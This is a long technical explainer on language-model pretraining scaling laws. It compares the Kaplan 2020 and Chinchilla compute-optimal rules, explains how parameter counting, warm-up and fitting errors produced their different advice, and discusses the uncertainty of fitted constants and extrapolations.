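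*Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* gives a general formula for the penalty for a wrong split, and the penalty depends only on how far the model is from its best size. With the constants above, a model twice its best size has about 3 per cent more reducible loss, and making up the difference would take about 19 per cent more compute. A model four times its best size would need almost twice the compute.

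For Gopher, the fitted law gives a parameter term of 0.050 and a data term of 0.132, so most of the reducible loss comes from too little training text. For Chinchilla, the terms are 0.081 and 0.075. The law predicts losses of 2.00 for Gopher and 1.97 for Chinchilla, a gap of about 0.03. Their measured perplexities on WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, were 7.75 and 7.16, a gap in loss of about 0.08. The two gaps are only loosely comparable because the law's constants describe DeepMind's training mixture, not Wikipedia. Still, the larger measured gap is consistent with the suspicion that Chinchilla's other improvements also helped.

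The exponent on compute is 0.3478 × 0.3658/(0.3478 + 0.3658), or about 0.178, so doubling compute multiplies the reducible loss by 2^(−0.178), or 0.884. With compute doubled to 1.2 × 10²² operations, the best model has 9.9 billion parameters and is trained on 201 billion tokens, each about 1.4 times as many as before. Its predicted loss is 2.131, which is 0.041 lower than before. The next doubling would lower the loss by another 0.036. Halving the reducible loss would take about 49 times the original compute.

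If the developer used the whole doubling of compute for a larger model and kept the training data fixed, the predicted loss would fall by 0.039 instead of 0.041. Using it all for more data would also lower the loss by 0.039. The split hardly matters for one doubling, but the error builds up if the developer repeats it. After ten doublings used only to add parameters, the data term is still 0.173 and the predicted loss is 2.006. With the best split, the developer would reach that loss with about 34 times the original compute instead of 1,024 times.

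### Why the exponents alone do not give the split

A small percentage increase in N lowers the loss in proportion to α times the parameter term, and the same percentage increase in D lowers it in proportion to β times the data term. The choice between parameters and tokens therefore depends on the sizes of the terms as well as the exponents. In the re-estimated law β is a little larger than α, but adding tokens can still help less than adding parameters if the data term is sufficiently smaller than the parameter term.

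For the model with 1 billion parameters and 1 trillion tokens, these products are 0.124 for parameters and 0.031 for tokens, so adding 1 per cent to the model helps four times as much as adding 1 per cent to the text, even though the exponent for parameters is smaller. For the model with 20 billion parameters and 50 billion tokens, the products are 0.044 and 0.093, so adding 1 per cent to the text helps about twice as much. The exponents are the same in both cases, so they are not enough to determine which to increase.

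The comparison also misleads about growth. In the formulas for the best split, N grows as C^(β/(α+β)), with the data term's exponent in the numerator, so N should grow faster than D when β is larger than α. Richman (2026), in *Scaling Laws, Tabular Data and Actuarial Ratemaking Models*, calls this an apparent paradox and explains that a term with a large exponent shrinks quickly, so it needs only a small share of the extra compute, and the slower term becomes the bottleneck.

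Richman's example comes from insurance, where neural networks predict how many claims motorists will make. For one family of networks, the exponent was 0.409 for data and 0.148 for parameters. Although the data exponent was much larger, the best plan was to grow the parameters as C^0.73 and the data as only C^0.27.

In the re-estimated language-model law the exponents are so close that the ratio of tokens to parameters barely moves. It falls from about 21 to 19 when compute grows tenfold. If the exponents were exactly equal, the ratio would be the same at every budget, and A and B would set its level:

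D/N = (B/A)^(1/α)

The best ratio of about 20 tokens per parameter comes from the relative sizes of A and B in DeepMind's runs, and need not hold for other text or training recipes. The models in *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025), trained on two newer collections of web text, did best at about 10 to 12 tokens per parameter. That ratio showed no trend as compute grew, which is what nearly equal exponents would produce. The way of counting parameters seems to matter less. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) refitted the DeepMind law with three ways of counting parameters, and the best ratio stayed at around 20 each time.

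### What a ladder run at one ratio hides

Once developers had a rule of 20 tokens per parameter, it was natural to build scaling ladders at that ratio. Each run is then a good small model, and the largest is close to what the developer intends to train. But problems arise when someone fits the full law to such a ladder and uses the fit to choose the split between model size and data.

Let both exponents be 1/3 and let every run use D = 20N, with N and D measured in the same scaled units. The reducible loss is then

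A/N^(1/3) + B/(20N)^(1/3) = (A + B/2.714)/N^(1/3)

because the cube root of 20 is about 2.714. The two terms have merged into one. A researcher can measure the sum A + B/2.714 very accurately, but the ladder contains no information about how much of it belongs to A and how much to B.

The sum is 2.00 for A = 1.227 and B = 2.098, for A = 1 and B = 2.714, and for A = 0.738 and B = 3.426. All three laws therefore predict the same loss for every run on the ladder, with a reducible loss of 2 at N = 1, 1 at N = 8 and 0.5 at N = 64. Extra runs at 20 tokens per parameter would not distinguish the laws, however many, large or precise the runs were.

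Yet the best ratio, (B/A)³, is 5 for the first law, 20 for the second and 100 for the third. The table gives the reducible loss that each law predicts for three models with the same compute, N × D = 1,280 in scaled units.

| A and B | Best tokens per parameter | Loss at 5 tokens per parameter | Loss at 20 | Loss at 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.227 and 2.098 | 5 | 0.974 | 1.000 | 1.098 |
| 1 and 2.714 | 20 | 1.027 | 1.000 | 1.036 |
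| 0.738 and 3.426 | 100 | 1.088 | 1.000 | 0.965 |

The column for 20 tokens per parameter shows the ladder, where the laws give the same loss. If the developer believes the law with a best ratio of 100 and the true best ratio is 5, the reducible loss will be 1.098 instead of 0.974. With both exponents equal to 1/3, the reducible loss falls as the 1/6 power of compute, so closing that gap would take about twice the compute. One run at 100 tokens per parameter would have distinguished the laws if the noise in the loss was well below 0.06.

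A ladder trained at a single ratio of tokens to parameters still gives the floor and the return on compute at that ratio. *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (Kricheli, Reid and colleagues, 2026) recommends that researchers with such a ladder report only the merged coefficient and make no claim about the separate contributions of N and D. Cerebras did something close to this with Cerebras-GPT, a ladder of models from 111 million to 13 billion parameters. It trained every model on 20 tokens per parameter and fitted loss against compute alone.

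Real exponents are seldom exactly equal, so one term shrinks slightly faster than the other, and a ladder can in principle separate them. But the effect is tiny. With the original Chinchilla exponents of 0.34 and 0.28, the ratio between the two terms changes by only 18 per cent over a 15-fold range of model sizes. With the re-estimated exponents it changes by 5 per cent. Kricheli and colleagues proved that the sensitivity of the calculation for A and B to noise grows as the inverse square of the gap between the exponents, so halving the gap quadruples the sensitivity. Lourie and colleagues found that forcing the exponents to be equal made little difference to how well their law predicted larger runs, so a very small gap is a realistic possibility.

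Kricheli and colleagues trained about 1,900 small models, with 5 to 77 million parameters, on five collections of text to see how much the choice of runs matters in practice. In one design, every run had one of twelve fixed ratios between 1 and 5 tokens per parameter. The other was a grid that crossed ten model sizes with twelve amounts of text. They fitted four kinds of scaling law to each design and tested the fits on the same held-out runs. The grid fits predicted better in 97.3 per cent of 1,500 comparisons, although the fixed-ratio fits had more closely matched the runs used to fit them.

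The two designs could also lead to very different splits of compute between model size and data. For models trained on Wikipedia, the fixed-ratio runs implied that the best N grows as C^0.36, while the grid implied C^0.68. The grid result is also suspect, because its fit estimated a floor of zero, which would mean that text is perfectly predictable. The example shows that the exponent for the split can depend more on the choice of runs than on the models.

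The comparisons behind the 97.3 per cent reuse the same trained models and differ mainly in how the fitting program started, so they are far from 1,500 independent experiments. In a small trial at 10 to 15 tokens per parameter, the grid won only 19 of 30 comparisons, which could be chance. When Kricheli and colleagues tested subsets of other groups' published runs, many of them with larger models, the grids won only about half the time against runs at several fixed ratios. So several ratios may do as well as a full grid if they are far enough apart. The problem with a single ratio is mathematical, and larger models don't remove it.

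The range of ratios also has to be wide. Li and colleagues warn that a narrow range may not include the best ratio, in which case the split is an extrapolation even at small scale. Hoffmann and colleagues covered a wide range in their runs, with 151 different ratios from 0.04 to 341 tokens per parameter, by Kricheli and colleagues' count. Of 24 published designs that Kricheli and colleagues checked, 13 failed their test for enough variation, and three of those used a single ratio.

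Twenty training runs are enough to estimate how much of the loss comes from limited model size (N) and how much from limited data (D). Ten of them use 20 tokens per parameter and ten use 400, with model sizes spread evenly on a logarithmic scale. The runs at 400 produce worse models than the same compute would at a lower ratio, but they are necessary because only runs that vary N and D separately can show the split.

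## Why the first two fitted laws gave different advice

In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI favoured using extra compute to enlarge the model, and several developers built very large models on that advice over the next two years. The later advice to increase parameters and tokens together replaced this rule. Researchers have since reproduced both results and trace most of the disagreement to how the 2020 study counted parameters and trained its smallest models.

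### The 2020 law

Kaplan and colleagues trained models with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters on 22 million to 23 billion tokens of web text. They described the loss with one equation:

L(N, D) = [(N_c/N)^0.74 + D_c/D]^0.103

N_c and D_c are fitted constants, about 6.4 × 10¹³ parameters and 1.8 × 10¹³ tokens. With unlimited text the second term is zero, and a billion-parameter model has a predicted loss of 2.32. Each doubling of the model's size then lowers the predicted loss by 5 per cent, however large the model, because the equation has no minimum loss above zero. Kaplan and colleagues knew that the curve must eventually flatten, but they saw no sign of this in their runs.

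In this equation D is the size of the dataset, and the model could read the same text several times. A standard run processed 131 billion tokens, nearly six passes through the full collection. The equation therefore cannot divide a compute budget by itself. For that, they fitted another one, in which S is the number of training steps, the adjustments a model goes through:

L(N, S) = (N_c/N)^0.077 + (S_c/S)^0.76

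The loss from too few steps shrinks with an exponent ten times as large as the loss from too few parameters, so steps need only a small share of any extra compute. If every step uses the same number of tokens, the formula for the best split gives N growing as C^0.91. The runs themselves gave C^0.88. Kaplan and colleagues then corrected for their batch size, the number of tokens in each step, which was wastefully large for small models. The corrected result was

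N ∝ C^0.73 and D ∝ C^0.27

"Big models may be more important than big data," they wrote.

Together the two exponents mean that D grows as N^0.37. Accounts of the study, including the survey by Li and colleagues, often give its advice as D ∝ N^0.74 instead. That relation describes how fast a dataset must grow to prevent overfitting, which happens when a model learns quirks of its training text that do not carry over to new text. Kaplan and colleagues warned that training on this much data is not usually the most efficient use of compute. A model eight times as large needs about five times as much text under the overfitting rule, but only about twice as much under the compute rule. Data grows more slowly than model size under both rules.

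Kaplan and colleagues also noted in the 2020 paper that their laws contradict one another at large scale. If tokens grow as slowly as C^0.27, the predicted loss eventually drops below the lowest loss that so little text could support. They estimated that this would happen at roughly 9 × 10²³ operations, give or take a factor of ten, and described that point as many orders of magnitude away. Gopher's training run, at 5.8 × 10²³ operations, fell within that range.

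### How far the two rules diverge

The 2020 study gives an exponent and also a specific model size, 1.3 billion parameters for a budget of 8.64 × 10¹⁹ operations. The table compares the study's rule with the rule of 20 tokens per parameter at three budgets. The table's predicted losses are based on constants that Besiroglu and colleagues re-estimated from DeepMind's runs.

| Compute (operations) | 2020 rule: parameters and tokens | 20 tokens per parameter: parameters and tokens | Predicted loss, 2020 rule | Predicted loss, 20 tokens per parameter |
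|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁰ | 1.4 billion, 12 billion | 0.9 billion, 18 billion | 2.567 | 2.554 |
| 10²² | 42 billion, 40 billion | 9 billion, 183 billion | 2.191 | 2.141 |
| 10²⁴ | 1.2 trillion, 139 billion | 91 billion, 1.8 trillion | 2.023 | 1.960 |

At 10²⁰ operations, close to the scale of the 2020 experiments, the two rules give nearly the same split between model size and text, and following the 2020 rule raises the loss by about 0.01. At 10²⁴ operations, the 2020 rule calls for a model 13 times as large as DeepMind's rule does, trained on a thirteenth of the text. A run split by DeepMind's rule would reach the same loss with about an eighth of the compute. These losses are calculated with DeepMind's constants, and the 2020 law would give the opposite ranking.

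Hoffmann and colleagues listed five of the largest models of the time, most of them trained on about 300 billion tokens. The last two columns below apply each rule to the model's training compute, estimated as 6ND.

| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Tokens per parameter | Size at 20 tokens per parameter | Size under the 2020 rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LaMDA (Google) | 137 billion | 168 billion | 1.2 | 34 billion | 284 billion |
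| GPT-3 (OpenAI) | 175 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 | 51 billion | 518 billion |
| Jurassic-1 (AI21 Labs) | 178 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 | 52 billion | 524 billion |
| Gopher (DeepMind) | 280 billion | 300 billion | 1.1 | 65 billion | 730 billion |
| MT-NLG (Microsoft and Nvidia) | 530 billion | 270 billion | 0.5 | 85 billion | 1.1 trillion |

All five models had far too little training text by the later standard. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated that a model of GPT-3's size needs about 3.7 trillion tokens, twelve times what GPT-3 was trained on. But none of the developers built a model as large as the 2020 rule recommended. Even MT-NLG was only half the recommended size, so the rule probably pushed developers towards larger models without setting their exact size.

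### Parameters left out of the count

An embedding table holds one list of numbers for each token in a model's vocabulary. Kaplan and colleagues left these parameters out of their parameter count, N, because models with different numbers of layers then fell on a single curve of loss against size. Tim Pearce and Jinyeop Song argue in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* that this omission, combined with the use of small models, caused most of the error in Kaplan's split of compute between model size and training data.

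The size of the table is proportional to the model's width, the length of each list. The number of other parameters grows roughly as the cube of the width, because developers add layers as they widen a model. From the sizes of DeepMind's models, Pearce and Song estimated the number of embedding parameters as 47,491 times the cube root of the number of other parameters. A model with 1 million other parameters has about 4.7 million in its embeddings, so the 2020 method would leave out more than four fifths of its parameters. In a model with 1 billion other parameters, the embeddings add less than 5 per cent.

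This distorts the calculation of the best split. Suppose the loss depends on total parameters, and a researcher increases the counted ones by 1 per cent. At 1 million counted parameters, the total rises by only 0.45 per cent, so enlarging the model appears to bring less than half the expected benefit, and training on more text looks better. At 1 billion, the total rises by 0.97 per cent, and the distortion nearly disappears. The best plan therefore seems to shift from data towards parameters as budgets grow, and a researcher who fits a power law to it will find N growing much faster than D.

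Pearce and Song derived the size of this effect at each scale. With the re-estimated DeepMind constants, their formula gives an apparent exponent for N of 0.76 in the smallest models. The exponent rises to almost 1 at around 2 million counted parameters, then falls to 0.61 at 100 million and 0.54 at a billion, approaching the true value of 0.51. The curve isn't a power law, but a straight line through part of it can look like a good fit.

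They then generated artificial training curves from DeepMind's law for 20 model sizes covering the range of the 2020 study. Fitting those curves with embeddings left out gave an exponent of 0.78, or 0.74 with DeepMind's original constants. Both are close to the 0.73 that Kaplan and colleagues reported, so the same law produced both pieces of advice.

A small experiment supports this. Pearce and Song trained five models of 0.8 to 4.6 million parameters on a collection of books. Counting all parameters gave an exponent of 0.49, and leaving out the embeddings gave 0.74. The models read only 16 tokens at a time and were far smaller than any useful model, so the experiment mainly confirms the mechanism at small scale, where it is strongest.

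### What each correction did to the exponent

For *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, Tomer Porian and colleagues worked at close to the original scale, training models of 5 million to 901 million parameters on two collections of web text in more than 900 runs. They reproduced the uncorrected 2020 result, then changed the set-up in stages.

| Set-up | Exponent for best N, OpenWebText2 | Exponent for best N, RefinedWeb | Best tokens per parameter across budgets, RefinedWeb |
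|---|---|---|---|
| As in 2020 | 0.86 | 0.84 | 8 to 1,536 |
| Output layer counted | 0.70 | 0.71 | 9 to 232 |
| Warm-up shortened as well | 0.60 | 0.60 | 7 to 50 |
| Learning-rate decay matched to each run | 0.57 | 0.57 | 10 to 39 |
| Optimizer tuned, with no decay | 0.52 | 0.50 | 14 to 16 |

A model's output layer computes a score for each token in the vocabulary at every position. Kaplan and colleagues used the same parameters for this layer and the embedding table, and left them out of their compute estimates. Looking up an embedding takes almost no compute, but calculating the scores takes a significant amount. Porian and colleagues found that the omission understated compute by about 10 per cent for larger models and 90 per cent for the smallest. Counting the layer lowered the exponent by about 0.13 to 0.17.

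Developers usually begin training with a warm-up, in which the learning rate starts very low and rises gradually. The 2020 study's warm-up lasted 3,000 steps, or about 1.6 billion tokens, whatever the size of the model. At small budgets the best run would otherwise have used about that many tokens or fewer, so it would have ended before the learning rate was high enough. Small models therefore needed extra text to get past the warm-up. This raised the best number of tokens at small budgets, so the number grew only slowly as the budget increased, and most of the extra compute appeared to belong in parameters. Porian and colleagues set the warm-up to one token per parameter, which lowered the exponent by another 0.10.

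Hoffmann and colleagues had suspected the other end of the schedule, where the learning rate decays. Kaplan and colleagues scheduled this decay over 131 billion tokens and measured losses partway through, which made short runs look worse than they were. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a recent survey, still similarly attributes the error to extrapolation from early training that had not converged.

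The best runs in the reproduction did end before the learning rate had decayed much, but this had little effect on the split between model size and training data. None of them used more than 10 billion tokens, by which point the learning rate had fallen by less than 1.5 per cent. When Porian and colleagues gave every run its own schedule, which took about twice the compute, the exponent only moved from 0.60 to 0.57. A constant learning rate with good tuning then gave the DeepMind result. Decay isn't needed to find the best split, but it is still worth using because it lowers the loss considerably, even in larger runs.

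At the compute budgets where small models were the best choice, batches of about half a million tokens gave them only a few hundred parameter updates. For each model size, Porian and colleagues separately tuned the batch size, the learning rate and an optimizer setting that smooths out noise. The fitted exponent then fell to about 0.5, and the predicted size at Chinchilla's compute came within 15 per cent of Chinchilla's actual size. They tuned at 20 tokens per parameter, which could favour that ratio, but judged from their tuning results that the effect was small.

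The published figure of 0.73 already included a correction for batch size. When Porian and colleagues kept their own tuning but restored the long warm-up and the uncounted output layer, they got 0.72. Those two choices can explain nearly all of the gap between the published rules.

How much each factor contributed is less certain. Pearce and Song moved the exponent from 0.49 to 0.74 by changing only how they counted parameters. This is a larger shift than Porian and colleagues found, probably because embeddings took up more of Pearce and Song's tiny models. Li and colleagues object that Porian and colleagues used only 16 training runs for a fit and interpolated losses between checkpoints. The objection is fair for the fits with a constant learning rate, where one run per model size supplied the losses at every budget. It applies less to the test of learning-rate decay, where Porian and colleagues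 trained seven models separately for each budget.

All these problems matter less at larger scales. Shortening the warm-up and tuning the optimizer each lowered the loss by as much as 0.5 at the smallest budgets, but made little difference at the largest. The output layer also becomes a negligible part of a large model. According to Hoffmann and colleagues, many of the 2020 models had fewer than 100 million parameters, while most of DeepMind's had more than 500 million. Kaplan and colleagues might well have found the later rule if they had made the same choices with larger models.

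### When a counting error matters

In *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues recalculated the sizes of the 50 models in DeepMind's study from their published widths and numbers of layers. The sizes given by the standard formula differed from the reported sizes for every model, by 7.4 per cent on average and by up to 15.2 per cent. A formula that assumes slightly larger attention layers, which relate tokens to one another, matched the reported sizes of 44 of the 50 models.

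The choice of count hardly affected the results. None of the five constants in the law changed significantly, and the best ratio of about 20 fell by only 0.6 to 1.2 for each tenfold increase in compute, depending on the count.

A little algebra shows why. Suppose a researcher overstates every model by the same factor c, so that the recorded size is cN. The parameter term can be rewritten as

A/N^α = A·c^α/(cN)^α

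If every recorded model size is too high by the same percentage, the fitted A is larger but the exponent does not change. With sizes 15 per cent too high and α and β about equal, the best ratio appears to be 17.4 tokens per parameter instead of 20. But a developer who plans a model with the same inflated count builds the same model, and trains it on the same text, as one who counts correctly.

A developer can misapply the data-to-parameter ratio by taking it from one study and counting parameters the way another does. At a billion parameters, the error might be a few per cent. At a million, the counts could differ almost sixfold if one includes embeddings and the other does not.

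Miscounting every model by the same number of parameters is more harmful, because the error is proportionally larger for small models. Schaeffer and colleagues tested this by shifting all the model sizes by up to about 40 million parameters in either direction, when the smallest model had 42 million. The fitted α ranged from 0.199 with the largest subtraction to 0.481 with the largest addition, while β showed no clear trend. With β at 0.366, the best N would grow as C^0.65 with the largest subtraction and as C^0.43 with the largest addition. Leaving out embeddings also subtracts parameters, and it moves the exponent toward the 2020 result.

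An error can also change steadily with model size. If the study had understated the sizes of its smallest models by about a quarter and overstated those of its largest by about a third, with the error changing smoothly in between, the fit would divide α by 1.1. The best ratio of tokens to parameters would then appear to halve over a 10,000-fold increase in compute, whereas in the correct fit it falls by about a fifth. Random mistakes in individual sizes mostly make the constants less certain.

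Before trusting a fitted split between model size and training data, a developer should check whether errors in the study are the same percentage for its smallest and largest models. These errors can come from training problems as well as from counting. For example, a warm-up that is too long raises the loss of small models much more than that of large ones, which tilts the fitted line in the same way.

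### One trend, two splits

Both studies saw loss fall smoothly as models, data and compute increased. Porian and colleagues plotted the lowest loss at each compute budget under every set-up, and the curves for the original 2020 set-up and the fully corrected one nearly coincide. In the original, the long warm-up and poorly chosen batch size made the losses too high, the uncounted output layer made the compute too low, and these errors happened to cancel. Yet the best model size N grows as about C^0.86 in the original set-up and C^0.5 in the corrected one, so a researcher who saw only loss against compute could not have told which advice was right.

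The reported exponents for compute also look further apart than they are. Kaplan and colleagues found an exponent of 0.057, which applies to the whole loss, while the re-estimated DeepMind law gives 0.178, which applies only to the part above the floor. For a model with a loss of 3.0 and a floor of 1.8, the DeepMind exponent implies that doubling compute removes 11.6 per cent of the 1.2 above the floor. That is about 0.14, or 4.6 per cent of the whole loss, so a researcher who ignored the floor would record an exponent of about 0.07. When Pearce and Song fitted their artificial curves without a floor, they got exponents of 0.066 to 0.069, close to the 2020 figure.

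The equations also differ in form, since the 2020 law includes an interaction between parameters and data and DeepMind's does not. Kricheli and colleagues fitted both forms to small runs at nearly compute-optimal ratios and tested them on runs at other ratios. On average, the 2020 form explained 50 per cent of the variation in loss and DeepMind's explained 78 per cent. Some of the weaker fits failed because the fitting program never moved two constants from their starting values.

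The idea that parameters and data interact may still be right. Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, combined the two laws by keeping DeepMind's separate exponents and floor but raising the sum of the two terms to a power k:

L = (A/N^α + B/D^β)^k + E

The new law reduces to DeepMind's when k = 1. In a published set of 404 runs, increasing N and D together lowered the loss by more than the two separate gains combined, which cannot happen if the loss is a simple sum of a term in N and a term in D. On the researchers' own grid of runs, the new law predicted the three largest held-out runs with an average error of 0.7 per cent, against 5.2 per cent for DeepMind's. On the published set, its error for the most distant runs was only slightly lower, at 2.3 per cent against 2.5.

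The formula for the best split is the same in both laws, because a power of a sum is lowest where the sum is lowest. But the fitted values of A, B, α and β differ, so the recommended ratio of tokens to parameters does too. Videau and colleagues report that the gap between the two laws' ratios widens to 100-fold at the compute budgets of the largest models. Their own law followed the measured ratios more closely, but they fitted it only to runs of up to about 4 × 10²¹ operations, less than a hundredth of Gopher's budget.

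## Why very different curves fit the same training runs

Videau and colleagues' law and DeepMind's law matched one published set of runs almost equally well, yet they can imply very different splits of a large compute budget between model size and training data. Part of that gap comes from the difference between the equations, but the choice of constants matters too. Two sets of constants for DeepMind's law can match the same runs about equally well and still give estimates more than tenfold apart for the compute needed to reach a given loss.

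### How a program finds the constants

A fit starts with a guess at the five constants E, A, B, α and β, which a program uses to predict the loss of every run. DeepMind's method, now the standard one, takes the difference between the logarithms of the predicted and measured losses. It squares small differences but counts large ones only in proportion to their size, so a few bad runs do not dominate the fit. The fitting error is the average of these values over all runs. The program repeatedly adjusts the constants to lower this error until the improvements become negligible.

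The fitting program may miss the best constants because the problem is non-convex. The error can have several separate low points, and the program settles in whichever one it reaches. Researchers therefore repeat the search from many starting guesses, 4,500 in DeepMind's case, and keep the best result. Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, point out that even then researchers cannot know how far the result is from the lowest possible error.

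The fitted constants can depend on the starting guess. When Li and colleagues refitted DeepMind's law to the Chinchilla runs, a search that started from DeepMind's published constants ended with almost the same values. Searching from a full grid of starting points found a fit with lower error.

### How the floor trades off against the exponent

Even with a perfect search, a high floor with a steep curve can look much like a low floor with a shallow one. Suppose three runs of a single recipe use 1, 10 and 100 units of compute and reach losses of 3.00, 2.60 and 2.32. The law is L = E + a·C^(−k).

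Under this law, each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the reducible loss by the same factor. The loss fell by 0.40 and then by 0.28, so the factor is 0.28/0.40 = 0.7, which makes k about 0.155. The successive falls form the series 0.40 + 0.28 + 0.196 and so on, which sums to 0.40/(1 − 0.7) = 1.33. The floor is 3.00 − 1.33 = 1.67.

Now suppose that the middle loss was wrong by 0.01 in either direction.

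| Middle loss | Exponent k | Floor | Predicted loss at 100,000 units | Compute needed for a loss of 1.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.59 | 0.181 | 1.80 | 1.95 | More than 10¹⁷ units |
| 2.60 | 0.155 | 1.67 | 1.89 | 2.9 million units |
| 2.61 | 0.129 | 1.48 | 1.82 | 180,000 units |

An error of less than half a per cent in one measurement determines whether the fitted curve puts a loss of 1.8 within practical reach. More runs would average out some of the noise, but a wider range of compute would help more, because the curve would bend more over that range.

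Some researchers avoid the trade-off by leaving out the floor, as the 2020 law did, but this makes the exponent too small. Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026), in *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, refitted the losses of six models from the public Pythia series, all trained on 300 billion tokens. Without a floor, the exponent for model size was about half as large as with one, and the squared error of the fit was nearly ten times as high. They warn that in practice the exponent can easily be too low by more than a factor of two.

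A planner who extends a fit without a floor will expect too much from extra compute, because the curve never levels off. In the invented example, this fit predicts that the next tenfold increase in compute will lower the loss by about 0.28, while the law with a floor predicts 0.20. After ten tenfold increases, the fit without a floor predicts a loss of about 0.64, well below the floor of 1.67. According to Barkeshli and colleagues, subtracting a floor first and then fitting a straight line is no safer, because it needs a very accurate estimate of the floor, which usually comes from the fit itself.

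### Chinchilla's constants, checked

The best-known fitting mistake is in the Chinchilla paper, whose direct fit disagreed with its two other methods. Besiroglu and colleagues recovered 245 runs from a chart in that paper, reading each model's size and compute from the position of its point and its loss, to within about 0.01, from the point's colour. They excluded five outliers, which had very little training text for their size and unusually high losses.

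| Constant | DeepMind, 2022 | Refit | Standard error of refit |
|---|---|---|---|
| E | 1.693 | 1.817 | 0.03 |
| A | 406 | 482 | 125 |
| α | 0.339 | 0.348 | 0.02 |
| B | 411 | 2,085 | 1,293 |
| β | 0.285 | 0.366 | 0.02 |

The two values of B differ fivefold, partly because a fit can trade the floor against the data term. For a run on 100 billion tokens, these two terms add up to about 2.00 with DeepMind's constants and 2.01 with the refitted ones, since the higher refitted floor makes up for the smaller data term. With unlimited parameters and text, the losses predicted by the two laws would differ by 0.12.

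Besiroglu and colleagues found two causes for the poor fit. One was that DeepMind's program averaged the errors over all runs instead of adding them up. With more than 400 runs, averaging made each improvement look hundreds of times smaller, so the program stopped too early. One of the Chinchilla study's lead authors has confirmed this.

The paper also rounded β from 0.2849 to 0.28. Because D is so large, this raises the data term by about 13 per cent at 100 billion tokens. Predicted losses rise by about 0.04, roughly as much as doubling compute would lower them at 6 × 10²¹ operations. Using the unrounded constants removes most of the visible misfit. The unfinished search still affects the split between model size and data, since by the replication's estimate DeepMind's constants imply about 70 tokens per parameter, compared with about 20 for the refit.

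The early stop also made the result look extremely precise. DeepMind reported that the best N grows as C raised to a power between 0.454 and 0.455. Researchers get such a range by resampling their own runs at random, with repeats, and refitting the law many times. DeepMind's refits hardly moved from their starting point, so they all gave nearly the same power. Besiroglu and colleagues repeated the resampling with 4,000 samples and found an 80 per cent range about 0.05 wide, 50 times as wide as DeepMind's. Uncertainty shrinks with the square root of the number of runs, so a range as narrow as DeepMind's would take 2,500 times as many runs, or about 600,000, and DeepMind probably had fewer than 500.

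By then, others had used the faulty constants. Besiroglu and colleagues note that the developers of TeenyTinyLlama, a small open model, used them to choose its size and training time. They also list a widely read post by nostalgebraist on running out of training data and some of Epoch AI's own forecasts.

### What papers leave out

Outsiders could check Chinchilla's fit because the paper described its method and the chart preserved the data. Many scaling studies offer less. Li and colleagues counted what their 51 papers reported:

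| Reported in the paper | Papers out of 51 |
|---|---|
| How the models were trained | 40 |
| Definitions of the variables in the equation | 36 |
| How the models were evaluated | 29 |
| How the curve was fitted | 28 |
| Analysis code | 19 |
| Metric scores or model checkpoints | 17 |

Twenty-three papers did not describe the fitting, and 15 did not explain how they counted parameters or operations. Most did not meaningfully test their law. Li and colleagues propose a checklist covering the equation and its assumptions, the training set-up, how the researchers collected losses from the runs, and the fitting program with its starting points and error measure.

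Their own refits show why these details matter. They used the reconstructed Chinchilla runs, the runs of Porian and colleagues and a set of their own models with 12 million to 1 billion parameters. In one test they kept only runs with at most 18 tokens per parameter, and in another only runs with at least 22. Above 10²² operations, fits to the first set put the best ratio below 18 and fits to the second put it above 22, so the results seemed to support whichever range of runs had been kept. Changing the error measure had a smaller effect, but the recommended model sizes still varied widely.

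Taking logarithms and fitting a straight line is a popular shortcut, but it is not advisable because the logarithm changes how errors are distributed and exaggerates those at small values.

### Fits that tie

Mlodozeniec and Frei asked how far two fits of similar quality can disagree. They used four published ladders of 81 to 149 runs each: DeepMind's Chinchilla runs, the runs Meta used to plan Llama 3, Apple's runs on the web-text collection DCLM, and the open Delphi suite. They fitted the five-constant law to each ladder in the standard way, with 3,125 starting points, and recorded the fitting error. They then searched for other constants with an equal or lower error that predicted the highest and lowest loss at 300 times the ladder's largest compute and 20 tokens per parameter.

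Among fits at least as good as the standard one, the highest estimate of the compute needed to reach the same loss was 14 times the lowest on one ladder of training runs and up to 146 times on another. The search for such fits was not exhaustive, so the real ranges could be wider.

These large ratios correspond to small differences in loss, because all the curves are nearly flat at such large budgets. Under the refitted Chinchilla law, the reducible loss at 300 times the ladder's largest budget is about 0.145, and 14 times as much compute would lower it by only about 0.05. The curves therefore agree well enough for a rough forecast of the loss, but not for deciding how much hardware a target loss requires.

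Better searching would remove part of the disagreement. The standard fits had errors between 2 and 180 per cent above the lowest possible, so on some sets of runs other curves could match the data much better. On the Llama 3 runs, a search from 32 starting points found a better fit than one from 3,125. The larger search missed this fit because the two grids had no starting points in common.

Even a nearly perfect search for the best fit can leave very different curves. Mlodozeniec and Frei generated ten synthetic losses between 10¹⁷ and 10²¹ operations, added 2 per cent noise, and fitted a law with only a floor, a coefficient and an exponent. Two fits had errors within 1 per cent of the lowest possible, but their compute estimates differed 74.6-fold when extrapolated to 300 times the training range. Mlodozeniec and Frei designed the data to allow several good fits, so a gap this large may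 not be typical.

### Putting a guaranteed range on the forecast

To know that a fit is within 1 per cent of the best, one has to rule out every fit that is better by more than that, including those that no search has tried. Mlodozeniec and Frei do this with branch and bound, which rules out whole regions of possible constants at a time.

They first rewrite the law so that raising any constant never lowers the predicted loss of any run. To do this, they replace each exponent α with e^(−α), which gets larger as the curve gets shallower, and measure N and D relative to the smallest run. A region is a box with a lowest and a highest value for each constant. Its lowest corner gives the lowest predictions of any fit inside it, and its highest corner gives the highest.

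Suppose every fit in a box predicts a loss between 2.3 and 2.5 for one run, and the measured loss is 2.6. Every fit in the box then misses that run by at least 0.1. Combining these smallest possible misses over all runs gives a lower bound on the error of any fit in the box. If this bound is higher than the error of a fit the program has already found, the program discards the whole box. Otherwise it cuts the box in two and repeats the test on each half. It stops when no remaining box could hold a fit that beats the best one found by more than a chosen tolerance.

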